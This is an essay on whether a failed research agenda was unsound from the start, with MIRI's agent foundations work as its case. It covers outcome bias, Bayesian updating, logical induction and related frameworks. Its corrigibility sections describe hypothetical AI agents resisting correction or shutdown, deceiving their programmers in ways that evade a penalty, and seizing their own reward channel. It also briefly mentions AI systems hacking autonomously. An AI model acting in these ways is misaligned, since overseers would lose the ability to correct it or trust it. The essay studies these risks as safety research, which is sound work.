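# Does the failure of a research agenda show that it was unsound from the start?

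## What counts as failure, and what would make an agenda unsound?

A research agenda consists of a main aim, a list of problems whose solutions researchers think will lead to that aim, and methods for solving them. Researchers may pursue an agenda for a decade or more, and some agendas end without reaching the main aim they were started to achieve. Funders, critics and the researchers then ask whether the agenda was a reasonable attempt that failed or a mistake from the start. Their answer affects what they support next and whose forecasts they trust.

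Agent foundations, a recent case, is research that seeks a mathematical theory of how an ideal agent embedded in the world should reason and decide. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, took it up as a route to artificial intelligence that stays safe once it is more capable than people. MIRI made this work its focus in 2013 and employed a team on it until the end of June 2024. The researchers proved theorems but did not produce a theory from which anybody could build a safe AI. Does that show that MIRI should never have started?

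Whether a research agenda's failure shows that it was unsound from the start depends on what "failed" and "unsound" mean, and each can mean several things. Until we separate those meanings, we can't settle the question by pointing to eleven years without the main result, or to the fact that good bets often lose.

### What was the aim?

Whether an agenda failed depends on its main aim, and this agenda's aim can be read in more than one way. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014), which set out the agenda, names three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, specifying beneficial goals formally, and making sure that the agent helps its programmers correct their mistakes. It promises only research that will make these challenges easier to meet later. If "easier" is the standard, almost any useful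 theorem counts as success, and the agenda could hardly have failed.

The same document contains a stricter standard. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to do for general intelligence what Claude Shannon had done for chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play chess, because no move follows of necessity from the position on the board. In 1950 Shannon described an idealised solution, which was to set out the possible continuations as a branching tree and work back from the ends. No computer could search the whole tree, but anyone who understood the description knew what a practical chess program had to approximate. MIRI therefore had a definite aim, and did not reach it. MIRI's chief executive wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that the field had made little progress relative to what the problem requires, "including at MIRI".

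A partial result solves or makes progress on a problem on the list without reaching the main aim. One problem on MIRI's list was to design preferences that make an agent shut down when someone presses a button but give it no reason to cause or prevent the press. Soares and Fallenstein credit Stuart Armstrong with a partial solution but say it is not fully satisfactory. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) claimed a larger result, "a major breakthrough in logical uncertainty", the problem of reasoning well about logical and mathematical claims when one cannot work out everything that follows from what one knows.

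The number of partial results does not measure how close an agenda is to its goal, since a theorem may solve a problem on the agenda's list even if solving the whole list would bring the goal no closer. An early contributor to agent foundations, credited in one of the field's papers with the paper's main result, took part in the discussion of *What just happened*, a 2026 retrospective on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend). The contributor called agent foundations "only" an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy, and saw little connection between it and the AIs that companies are now developing.

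### Five ways to stop short

A research agenda ends most clearly when someone proves that its main aim is impossible. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann ended the search for a way to square the circle with ruler and compass by proving that no such method exists. The agent foundations agenda did not end with a proof like this.

More often progress stalls and the researchers lose hope, as happened with a set of engineering-heavy directions that MIRI began in 2017. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* repeats a December 2020 passage in which Nate Soares wrote that this push had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. His verdict did not cover agent foundations, which is a different agenda.

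The problem for agent foundations was time. MIRI's June 2024 newsletter reported that Soares and Yudkowsky had grown pessimistic, as AI capabilities advanced, about such work giving significant results "within the relevant timeframes". That judgement depends on both how fast the research moves and when the results are needed. In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein were writing for readers who thought smarter-than-human AI was probably decades away. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* reports a poll of most MIRI researchers in autumn 2023, in which the median respondent expected artificial general intelligence in nine years. An agenda that needs thirty years can therefore go from being on schedule to being hopeless because expectations about AI have changed, even if the research itself has not.

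An agenda can also end because it loses its staff or funding. OpenAI launched its Superalignment team in 2023 to solve the alignment problem in four years, and disbanded it the next year after both of its leaders had left. MIRI, a critic of OpenAI's safety record, noted in the same newsletter that one of them, Jan Leike, said the team had struggled to get the computing power it needed. We can learn a good deal about an employer from such an ending, but almost nothing about whether the research plan was sound.

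Finally, another approach may make an agenda's main aim unnecessary. If engineers learn to make AI safe by working on existing machine-learning systems, a general theory of ideal agents becomes less urgent. One participant in the discussion of *What just happened* thinks that events have "resoundingly vindicated" the people who bet on such work. Someone replied that the prediction that AI would come close to general intelligence without any new theory of intelligence has held up, but that this doesn't show that the research strategy built on it makes the resulting systems safe. They pointed to recent incidents in which AI systems had hacked autonomously. On the evidence in that exchange, agent foundations has not become unnecessary.

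Real cases combine these kinds of failure. In the discussion of *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), someone at MIRI explained that the leadership no longer had enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though the writer personally thought its existence was net-positive. Another commenter reported that a new network had applied for funding for several of the departed researchers and had received only small amounts. So the agenda ended at MIRI, and some of its researchers carry on with less money. The ending at MIRI is the one that matters for whether MIRI should have begun the agenda, but whether anyone can reach the main aim is still open.

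### Four ways to be unsound

A critic who calls an agenda unsound may have any of four faults in mind.

- Its premise is false or unsupported: solving the listed problems would not serve the main aim. Astrologers could perfect the calculation of horoscopes and still not predict the harvest.
- Its target is unattainable. Nobody will build a perpetual motion machine.
- Its method is unsuitable: others could reach the target, but not this way. An astronomer who works with the naked eye will not find the moons of Mars.
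- It is a bad bet at the price: the chance of success, multiplied by the value of success, does not cover the cost. A government that spent its whole medical budget on a one-in-a-million cure for hiccups would be making such a bet.

An agenda can have one of these faults without the others. Astrologers have an attainable target, a suitable method and low costs, and their only fault is a false premise. The inventor of a perpetual motion machine has a true premise, since such a machine would supply free power, but an unattainable target. Others can therefore check the claim that an agenda was unsound only if the critic says which fault it had.

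Readers found different faults in agent foundations as soon as MIRI published the agenda. In the discussion of *MIRI's technical research agenda* on LessWrong, a forum for debate about reasoning and AI, one reader doubted the premise that a useful theory of safety could come before advanced machine intelligence. He thought the two would have to develop together. Soares agreed that a prototype would be immensely valuable, but replied that none existed and that Shannon's theoretical work had still been great progress.

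Mark Friedenbach criticized the agenda's target. He argued that general intelligence is the process of generating and using rules of thumb, not an ideal function that those rules approximate, and that it is general because it keeps changing, including its goals. On this view, a human-like intelligence with fixed goals is close to a contradiction in terms, and he compared the search for a computable function of general intelligence to the search for El Dorado. Soares answered that the reliability he wanted was compatible with a system that keeps learning. He added that anyone who can build such a system with limited computing power should be able to explain how to do it with unlimited power, which is the easier problem. He said he had seen no such explanation that would reliably work.

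This argument continued in the 2026 discussion of *What just happened*, where one commenter thought intelligence was too complicated for theories like those of physics. Someone replied that people could have said the same about motion before Newton and about life before Darwin. The reply is weaker than it looks because all its examples come from fields where someone did find a theory, and its author grants that people have looked for theories in other fields without finding them. But it does support the narrower point that, before a theory exists, it is very hard to tell a messy subject from one that nobody has yet understood.

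The objection to the method used bridges and aircraft as examples. Engineers knew the basic laws, but materials and air flow were too complicated for theory alone, so they had to experiment as they went. In the same discussion of *MIRI's technical research agenda*, Soares accepted that practical work was necessary, but he did not think the systems of the day were close enough to general intelligence for experiments on them to matter later. Someone who rejects that judgement can grant the premise and the target and still think that MIRI went about the work in the wrong way.

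On whether the agenda justifies the resources it uses, Soares and Fallenstein argue that early work may turn out to be irrelevant, but that making no preparations carries larger risks. This compares the agenda with doing nothing, whereas a funder would want to compare it with the best other safety research the same people could have done. Soares and Fallenstein only partly address that comparison, by choosing problems that few others were working on. The harm done by failing also matters. One participant in the discussion of *What just happened* defended MIRI's plan because it would fail "gracefully", since its first step was theory, and if the theory never came, nobody would have spent money and computing power on systems they did not understand. The resources given to an agenda can also change over time. In July 2016 MIRI moved about half of its research time to a second agenda, on machine-learning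 systems, and kept the other half on the first.

### Judging a bet before and after

Suppose a stranger offers you, for £1, the right to £4 if a fair coin lands heads. You would gain £1 on average, so you should accept, even though half the people who accept will lose their pound. Now suppose the offer is £2 if a fair die shows a six, also for £1. You would lose about 67p on average, so you should refuse, even though one in six of the people who accept will make a profit.

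Judging a decision ex ante means judging it by what the decision-maker could know at the time. Judging it ex post means using knowledge of what happened afterwards. Ex ante, the coin bet is good and the die bet is bad, however the coin and the die land. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, quote Edwards's line "A decision is therefore a bet" and his conclusion that a decision's quality depends on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome.

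For all four faults, an agenda's soundness depends on what people knew when it began. The Greek geometers who tried to square the circle with ruler and compass had an unattainable target, but they had no means of knowing that, so their attempt was not unsound. An agenda's target makes it unsound only if, given what people knew at the time, it was unreasonable to think that anyone might reach it. Likewise, a premise that later turns out false makes an agenda unsound only if it was unreasonable to accept it at the time.

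People switch between the ex ante and ex post standpoints without noticing. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a questioner asked which of MIRI's failures had been justifiable given what it knew at the time. A MIRI employee, speaking personally, answered that a research push of 2020 and 2021 had been "absolutely the right bet" although essentially nothing came of it. That verdict is ex ante, whether or not it is correct. The employee also called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time", but supported this ex ante verdict with ex post reasons, namely the good research that the team went on to produce and the influence of its ideas. A critic who replies that the team never solved the problem makes the same mistake by using a later failure to judge the original decision.

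So far this favours the people who started agent foundations. But everyone knows the odds with the coin and the die, whereas nobody knew the odds that agent foundations would reach its main aim. Soares and Fallenstein said only that the problems seemed open to progress and that it was "less clear whether they can be fully solved". Baron and Hershey explain the difference with a deck of cards. Someone who draws from an ordinary deck, putting the card back each time, learns nothing about the deck, but someone who doesn't know what proportion of the cards is red learns a little from every draw. Research is like the unknown deck, so years of work without the main result are some reason to think that the odds of success were lower than the researchers hoped.

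How strongly an agenda's failure suggests that it was unsound depends on how often sound agendas also fail. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, accused Hershey and Baron, over a later paper of theirs, of a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of inferring A from B and "if A, then B". Whether or not the charge was fair, the mistake is easy to make about research agendas. Unsound agendas usually fail, but it does not follow that an agenda that failed was probably unsound, since sound agendas may usually fail too.

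Even if the deck turns out to be nearly all black, the first bet on red was foolish only if the player had evidence of this and ignored it. Baron and Hershey do, however, allow a judge who doesn't know what information the decision-maker had to treat the outcome as a clue to that information. A judge who knows nothing else may reasonably start by supposing that a disaster came from a bad decision. Judging agent foundations takes less guesswork, because the 2014 document and the objections readers raised when it appeared are public.

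An agenda that lasts eleven years also involves more than one decision. Baron and Hershey point out that what people learn about the odds from an outcome can help them only within a sequence of similar decisions. MIRI decided to take up agent foundations in 2013, to keep half its research time on it in 2016, and to stop supporting the team in 2024. The results of the early years came too late to inform the decision to start, but they were available for later decisions about whether to continue. Someone can therefore think, without contradiction, that MIRI was right to start but continued for too long, or that it stopped too soon.

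## What did agent foundations set out to do, and what did it achieve?

MIRI wanted people to have good grounds for trusting a machine more capable than themselves, and Soares and Fallenstein did not think testing could provide those grounds. They describe a computer search, reported by Bird and Layzell in 2002, that was meant to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. Instead, the search turned the tracks on the motherboard into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. It could not have found this trick in a simulation that contained only the parts its designers thought relevant. A machine more inventive than its testers might find many such tricks after the tests were over, and some might be disastrous.

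The main aim was therefore to understand formally why a capable system would behave well. Soares and Fallenstein divide this understanding into an exact description of the problem the system has to solve and an explanation of why the practical system solves it. Nobody could give the explanation before such systems existed, so the agenda concentrated on the description, the part Shannon had supplied for chess.

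Soares and Fallenstein put a problem on their list only if researchers could make progress on it immediately, few others were working on it, solving it would help make AI safe and not merely capable, and people could not safely leave it to an AI. They left out program verification, the use of proofs to show that software meets its specification, because many people already studied it, though it is crucial for reliable systems. They kept the problem of getting a machine to accept correction, because programmers should not trust a machine to solve that problem if it has reasons to deceive them.

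MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists six supporting papers, one for each problem area. Four of the six areas fell under "highly reliable agent designs", and outside assessments in 2016 and 2017 called this core of the agenda highly reliable agent design (HRAD). The name "agent foundations" dates from July 2016, when MIRI retitled the overview to distinguish it from its new machine learning work.

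### The problems on the list

The first area concerns an agent that has to learn about a world it is part of. An ideal already existed for an agent outside its world. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that considers every environment a computer could simulate, gives more weight to those that a shorter program can produce, and drops those that its observations contradict. In 2000 Marcus Hutter added actions and rewards to define AIXI, an agent that picks the action with the highest expected reward across all these environments. No computer could run AIXI, but it shows what a perfect learner would do.

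In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare AIXI to Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei watches the screen, presses the buttons and can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. Similarly, AIXI is uncomputable and its hypotheses cover only computable environments, so none of them describes a world with AIXI in it. Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei with Emmy, a robot who lives in the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot store even one complete and accurate hypothesis about it, and ruling out false hypotheses does her little good if the true one was never on her list. She is made of the same stuff as everything else, so she can alter herself, and she may meet a copy of herself.

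An agent also needs goals that refer to the world. AIXI maximises a reward that it receives through its observations, and Soares and Fallenstein point out that a very capable agent of this kind would probably take control of its own observation channel. Suppose you want a machine to make diamonds, and you define diamond as an arrangement of carbon atoms. The machine's model of the world is a computer program, so you need a way to identify which parts of the program represent the atoms. You also need to determine what happens to the goal when the machine learns quantum physics and its model no longer contains atoms as you defined them.

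The next area was decision theory. An agent compares what would happen if it took different actions, but a deterministic program in a deterministic world will only ever take one of them. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the difficulty with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A program that plays against an exact copy of itself and uses ordinary causal reasoning will treat the copy's move as fixed and defect, even though the two programs must make the same move. A better theory would take this connection into account, but it would need a criterion for what counts as a copy. The criterion would have to settle cases such as the same algorithm written in another programming language, or a program that makes the same move 98% of the time.

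Demski and Garrabrant show that an agent can choose badly even without a copy. Their agent wants money and may take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It searches for a proof of some sentence of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds one in which x is larger than y, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the sentence "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". Suppose P has a proof. Then the agent finds it and takes the $5. This makes the first half of P true, and the second half is also true, because in logic an "if" sentence with a false condition counts as true. So if P has a proof, P is true, and the agent's proof system can prove this. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 states that whenever a system can prove "if P is provable, then P", it can prove P. So P does have a proof, and with enough time to search,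 the agent finds it and takes the $5. Thinking longer would not change its choice, because its reasoning contains no error.

The third area was logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things you already know. You may know every lever and pulley in a complicated machine and still not know where the ball will come out. Standard probability theory can't represent this uncertainty because it assumes that a reasoner knows all the consequences of its beliefs. Soares and Fallenstein needed a theory that could, both for its own sake and for the other problems. An agent inside the world it reasons about can never work out all the consequences of its model, and asking what would happen if a program did something other than what it does means reasoning about a logical impossibility.

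The fourth area concerned trust in more capable successors. A machine that improves itself, or builds a better machine, has to judge something smarter than it is. If it could work out everything its successor would do, the successor would not be smarter, so it has to trust the successor on general grounds. The natural grounds are that the successor reasons as it does and that its own reasoning is sound. But Gödel showed that a sufficiently strong, consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency, and agents that trust their future selves on these grounds become inconsistent. Agents that trust their future selves without a reason may put off a task for ever because they can always do it later. Demski and Garrabrant report that the solutions so far covered only limited sorts of agent, such as one that accepts any outcome above a fixed standard.

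The agenda's remaining areas were corrigibility (an agent's willingness to let people correct it) and value learning (learning what people want). An agent with a goal has a reason to stop people from changing it. If its programmers add a penalty for deceiving them, the agent has a reason to deceive them in ways that their definition of deception misses. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an agent that would have no motive to deceive. They could not define this formally, so they worked on toy cases such as the shutdown button. In 2019, Demski and Garrabrant still listed corrigibility among the major open problems.

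*Embedded Agency* rearranges most of this list around Emmy and adds the problem of an agent whose parts pursue goals of their own. It also describes the purpose of the work differently. Soares and Fallenstein had presented their problems as worth understanding for the sake of safe AI. Demski and Garrabrant treat them as "an *intellectual puzzle*, and not as an *instrumental strategy*", and compare the work to science rather than engineering. They worry that future developers will build powerful systems with confused ideas of what an agent is. They do not expect anyone to write an AI in formal logic, or a particular AI to fail because it is bad at counterfactuals. They hope to collect enough insight to make the alignment problem "more manageable". This is a reasonable way to do research, but "more manageable" is as loose a standard of success as the 2014 promise to make the challenges easier.

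### Logical induction

The breakthrough that MIRI announced in 2016 was an answer to the problem of logical uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) begins with a defect in probability theory. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. In the logician's sense of "implies", any statement implies a true one, so 1 + 1 = 2 implies that the digit is a 7. A perfectly consistent reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even before doing any calculation. No reasoner with limited time can meet this standard, so it needs a different one.

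Garrabrant and colleagues answer with an imaginary stock market. Every mathematical statement has a share, which is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner has to buy and sell each share at a price that matches its probability for the statement, so a probability of 75% is a price of 75 cents. A slow process publishes theorems. By day n, for instance, it might have published everything that can be proved from the standard axioms of arithmetic in n characters or fewer. The traders are computer programs that see the history of prices and place orders each day. They have to be efficient, meaning that their running time may grow like some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, but not like 2ⁿ.

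A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not, when we value its shares in every way that the published theorems have not yet ruled out. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked about $5, and it gains 50 cents every day from then on. A trader can also profit without knowing which statements are true. If the axioms prove "A or B" but prove neither A nor B, ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents cost $5 in total and are together worth at least $10.

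A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no efficient trader can exploit. This weakens an older test of rationality, due to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, under which your beliefs are irrational if a bookmaker could offer you a set of bets that you are sure to lose. That test is too strict for anyone with limited time, since a bookmaker can beat you by knowing one theorem that you don't. The weaker test allows you to lose some money to people who know more mathematics, as long as nobody with an efficient method can keep taking money from you forever.

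It is not obvious that such prices exist, because a statement can refer to its own price. One example is "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents". At 49 cents the statement is true and its share is worth $1, so traders should buy. At 50 cents it is false and its share is worthless, so they should sell. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling, they would buy or sell at every price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change continuously with the price, so a trader who buys at one price and sells at another must place no order at some price in between.

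The main theorem is that a computer can calculate the prices of a logical inductor for any process that publishes the theorems. The proof combines all the efficient traders, which a program can list, into one firm. The firm includes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and no copy can lose more than its budget. The firm divides the orders of trader number k with a budget of b dollars by 2 to the power k + b. If one trader could gain without limit, the firm would too, because these weights limit the firm's losses on all the other traders to $2 in total. Each day the algorithm uses the firm's orders to find prices at which the firm can gain only a tiny amount. These amounts add up to a finite sum, so the firm never gains without limit, and therefore no trader does.

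Many good properties follow from this criterion. The argument is usually that if the prices lacked the property, some trader could exploit that to make money. For example, if a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, so every price must converge. The price of every theorem must approach $1, and the price of every statement that the axioms refute must approach $0.

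A logical inductor also learns to price theorems highly long before they are proved. Suppose a program quickly writes out a list of theorems, but the first takes a day to prove, the second ten days, the third a hundred, and so on. As n grows, the price of the nth statement on day n still approaches $1, even though its proof may be thousands of years away. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims to start believing the next ones. Where no efficient method can find a pattern, the prices settle on the right frequency. For example, if no such method can predict the late digits of pi, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" tends to 10 cents.

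A logical inductor also learns what its own current probabilities are, and it trusts its later beliefs more than its present ones. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter version of the work, also emphasises the inductor's trust in its own reasoning. This trust matters for the agenda because trusting a future self is a simple case of trusting a successor, and Gödel's results had ruled out the direct way to achieve it.

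Garrabrant and colleagues listed 17 properties that people have wanted from a reasoner of this kind. They designed their algorithm to have two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that ten others follow. This is good evidence that they had found the right criterion, or something close to it, because a definition merely fitted to the list would not imply so many properties beyond the few it was designed to have.

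But nobody can use the algorithm. It has to run through ever more traders and search for prices that suit them all, and it is guaranteed to behave well only in the long run. For any logical inductor, no computable rule can tell you how many days to wait until the price of a given theorem stays above a given level. Such a rule would let you decide, for every statement of arithmetic, whether it is a theorem, which no procedure can do. You would search for a proof while checking, for levels ever closer to $1, whether the price was still too low after the waiting time. One of these searches would have to succeed, since the price of a statement without a proof settles below $1. There is also no way to direct the algorithm at a single question, such as Goldbach's conjecture. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

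Being impractical does not count heavily against the algorithm by the agenda's own standard, since Shannon's full tree of chess moves was impractical too. Garrabrant and colleagues hope that it will lead to usable methods, as Solomonoff's uncomputable predictor did. Machine learning now commonly consults many predictors, rewarding the accurate ones and penalising the complicated ones. The more serious gap is in decision theory, the next problem on the list, which needed sensible answers to questions about impossible cases, such as what would follow if a program gave an output that it does not give. Giving such answers is one of the 17 properties, and Garrabrant and colleagues say it is unclear whether their algorithm has it. Logical induction went a long way towards solving logical uncertainty, but it did not supply the counterfactuals that decision theory needed.

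### Cooperation, prediction and choice

Löb's theorem, which leads an agent to take $5 instead of $10, also produced one of the agenda's most attractive results. In 2014 Bárász and colleagues studied programs that play the prisoner's dilemma once, after reading each other's source code. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself, though you might expect neither program to find a proof and both to defect. If there is a proof that they cooperate, both programs find it and cooperate. Their proof system can therefore prove "if it is provable that we cooperate, then we cooperate", so by Löb's theorem it can prove that they cooperate, and both programs find that proof.

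FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as its logic proves only true statements. Soares and Fallenstein considered this ability to cooperate without being exploited a promising start on the problem of counterfactuals. The approach did not become a general theory of choice. Real agents seldom see each other's source code, and they predict each other imperfectly and without proofs. The five-and-ten problem also shows that an agent that acts on whatever it can prove about its actions may be misled by those proofs.

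Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares presented in 2017, is an attempt at the general theory. Under it, you treat your decision as the output of a mathematical function and choose the output that would have the best consequences, given that the same function may also run elsewhere. In the game against a copy, the copy's function has the same output as yours, so you should cooperate. The theory gives attractive answers in several cases where its rivals do badly. But it is a proposal, not a theorem, and to apply it you have to know what else would be different if a fixed function had a different output. We can tell by looking in simple cases, but nobody has a general method, and Demski and Garrabrant still named these logical counterfactuals as an open problem in 2019.

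A related result deals with agents that try to predict each other. If each agent simulates the other, it must also simulate the other's simulation of itself, and so on, so neither ever finishes. In 2015, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano avoided this problem with reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the same device. Where a definite answer would lead to a contradiction, the oracle answers at random. This allows agents to reason about other agents as ordinary parts of the world. As Demski and Garrabrant note, the agents still need unlimited processing power and know every consequence of their beliefs, so reflective oracles do not help with the problem of logical uncertainty.

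### Three later frameworks

From 2020, researchers at MIRI published frameworks that describe agents in new basic terms. Most earlier models start with an agent, an environment and a fixed channel between them. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames allow many ways of dividing a situation into agent and environment. A frame is a table in which each row is something the agent might do, each column is something the environment might do, and each cell contains the resulting world. The same world can appear in many tables that divide agent from environment differently.

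The table gives exact meanings to everyday words. An agent controls whether a window is open if one of its rows leads to an open window in every column and another leads to a closed window in every column. It observes whether it is raining if, for any two rows, there is a third that matches the first row in the cells where it rains and the second row in the cells where it doesn't. Garrabrant proved that an agent cannot both observe and control the same fact. If you could both observe and control the rain, you could choose to make it dry if it rains and to make it rain if it is dry, and no possible world fits that choice. MIRI (2020) identifies the main focus of the work as the definitions of a subagent, which is an agent that is part of another, and of the order of events in time. These definitions and theorems apply to tables that somebody has already written down, and they give an agent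 no method for finding the right table or deciding what to do next.

In 2021 Garrabrant followed this with finite factored sets, a way to work out the order of events from statistics. Suppose it rains on 20% of days and a rain gauge gives the wrong reading on 10% of days, whatever the weather. You have a record of the rain and the readings but don't know which depends on which. You can calculate from it that the gauge's errors are independent of the rain but not of the readings. The simplest account is that rain and errors are separate ingredients, and the reading combines them. In Garrabrant's theory, one variable comes before another if its ingredients are some of the other's, so the rain comes before the reading. His main theorem shows that this idea of separate ingredients corresponds exactly to independence in probability. The theorem holds for finite sets, and applying the theory to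 agents inside their worlds still required further research.

Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, addresses Emmy's problem that the truth about the world is too big to be one of her hypotheses. An ordinary hypothesis assigns a probability to everything that might happen, but an infra-Bayesian hypothesis may cover only part of the world. For instance, it might state that the bus comes every ten minutes and leave the weather unspecified. Mathematically, it is a set of probability distributions rather than a single one, and the agent chooses the action that does best in the worst case the set allows. Kosoy and Appel showed how such an agent can update on what it sees without abandoning its earlier plans. According to MIRI, the framework seemed to apply to an unusually wide range of the agenda's problems. Kosoy described it as "opening the way" to using learning theory on them,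 which suggests that most of the applications still lay ahead.

### What MIRI stopped, and when

In 2017, a year after it divided its research time between agent foundations and machine learning, MIRI began a separate programme that became its largest focus for the next few years. Its researchers looked for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" and ways to make parts of a machine's thinking transparent, and they experimented with some specific alignment problems. Soares hoped for a practical basis for safe AI that would not depend on gradient descent, the method of training neural networks through many small adjustments. MIRI kept most of this work confidential, so outsiders have seen little of what it found. Meanwhile, it continued its work on agent foundations in public.

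In December 2019 MIRI reported "steady progress" on the 2017 programme, but also disappointment with the concrete results. A year later, Soares said the programme had "largely failed". The update that included his statement listed Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism, both part of agent foundations, as MIRI's most interesting public work of the year.

Soares said he lost hope partly because the work was moving too slowly, given how soon he thought general AI might arrive and how hard he thought the alignment problem was. He thought the whole field was working to a deadline, so researchers whose progress was slow enough would do better to give up and try something else. Although he had seen the confidential work, he did not know whether the project had failed because of his and his colleagues' execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. Only a flaw in the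 theory would suggest that the programme's premise was false. Soares kept some hope in the theory, and some of the staff stayed on to look for a way to rescue the research.

MIRI (2024) says it began to retreat from alignment research in late 2020 and 2021 and turned to policy and public communication in 2023. By 2024 it had concluded that alignment research, at MIRI and elsewhere, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster", and it was asking governments to agree to halt development of the most advanced AI. Unlike the 2020 statement, this conclusion covers agent foundations.

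The cost of agent foundations is hard to work out from MIRI's accounts. MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, but these totals include the confidential programme and all of MIRI's other work.

### After MIRI

In August 2024 Abram Demski, co-author of *Embedded Agency*, announced on LessWrong that he had left MIRI when it changed strategy and was looking for funding to continue his research. MIRI said it still supported some alignment work, but its own new teams were for communication and technical governance.

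Research on the agenda's problems has continued elsewhere. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) revisits AIXI and the first problem on the 2014 list. AIXI predicts what it will observe, but it treats its own actions as free choices made from outside the world. The obvious repair is to let it predict its actions and observations together, by the same rules, as if one program produced both. But those predictions are reliable only if the whole sequence follows some pattern, and the agent's choices may not follow one. The paper therefore treats the actions as if an opponent had picked them and analyzes how wrong the predictions can get. Researchers had usually assumed that the repair fails, but more than ten years after Soares and Fallenstein posed the problem, the paper found no detailed analysis of it.

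## How strongly does failure count against an agenda?

Failure counts more strongly against an agenda the more likely a sound one would have been to succeed. If you buy one of the ten tickets in a raffle and lose, you shouldn't conclude that the organiser left your ticket out of the drum, because you would probably have lost even if it had been in there. If you bought nine of the ten and lost, you would have some reason to be suspicious.

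We can use Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising probabilities in light of evidence, to calculate how strongly failure counts against an agenda. For this calculation, an agenda is sound if its method can reach its target and unsound otherwise, regardless of the cost or whether anybody could have known at the start.

In the form that Arbital's *Bayes' rule* uses, the prior odds times the likelihood ratio equals the posterior odds. The prior odds are the odds you would have given before you knew the outcome. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the outcome is if the agenda is unsound than if it is sound. For a failed agenda this means:

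odds on "unsound" after the failure = odds before it × (chance of failure if unsound ÷ chance of failure if sound)

Suppose you start with odds of 1 to 1 that an agenda is unsound. You give an unsound agenda a 1% chance of success, because researchers occasionally drop their method and find another that works. You think the problem is so hard that even a sound agenda has only a 10% chance. The likelihood ratio for failure is then 99 ÷ 90, or 1.1, so learning that the agenda failed raises the probability that it was unsound only from 50% to about 52%.

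Now suppose that a sound agenda had an 80% chance of succeeding. The likelihood ratio is 99 ÷ 20, or about 5, and failure raises the probability of unsoundness from 50% to about 83%. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a failed agenda and still disagree about what its failure shows, because they had different estimates of how likely a sound agenda was to succeed.

Success would be more informative than failure in both cases. Even a sound agenda with only a 10% chance of success is ten times as likely to succeed as an unsound one, so success would raise the probability that the agenda was sound from 50% to about 91%.

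### Years without success

An agenda usually fails by going years without its main result, and each year makes it a little less likely that the agenda was sound. Suppose that a sound agenda succeeds at a constant rate of 5% a year and that an unsound one never succeeds. The chance that a sound agenda has not succeeded after t years is e^(−0.05t), which is 61% after ten years and 37% after twenty. For an unsound agenda, the chance is always 100%. If you initially gave the agenda a 50% chance of being sound, that probability falls to 0.61 ÷ (0.61 + 1), or about 38%, after ten years without success, and to about 27% after twenty.

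A year without success counts against an agenda in proportion to the work done on it that year. If half the team leaves, a year without success is about half as much evidence as before, and if everybody leaves, it is no evidence at all.

The constant rate is also an assumption, and the answer changes without it. Suppose that half of all sound agendas are easy and succeed at 20% a year, while the other half are hard and succeed at 1% a year. Ten years without success now lower the probability of soundness from 50% to about 34%, but the next ten lower it only to about 30%. By then nearly all the easy agendas would have succeeded, so if the agenda is sound it is almost certainly a hard one, and most hard ones take longer than twenty years. Other agendas can't succeed early because the researchers have to build their tools first, so early years without success are not evidence against them.

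Early progress, or the lack of it, can change the probability that an agenda is sound long before the main result is due. Suppose that four in five sound agendas solve their first problem within three years, but only one in five unsound agendas do. If you start out thinking an agenda is 50% likely to be sound, that should rise to 80% if the researchers solve the problem in time and fall to 20% if they don't. A quick start can also make later delays count for more, because if you conclude from it that the whole problem is easy, you should expect the main result soon.

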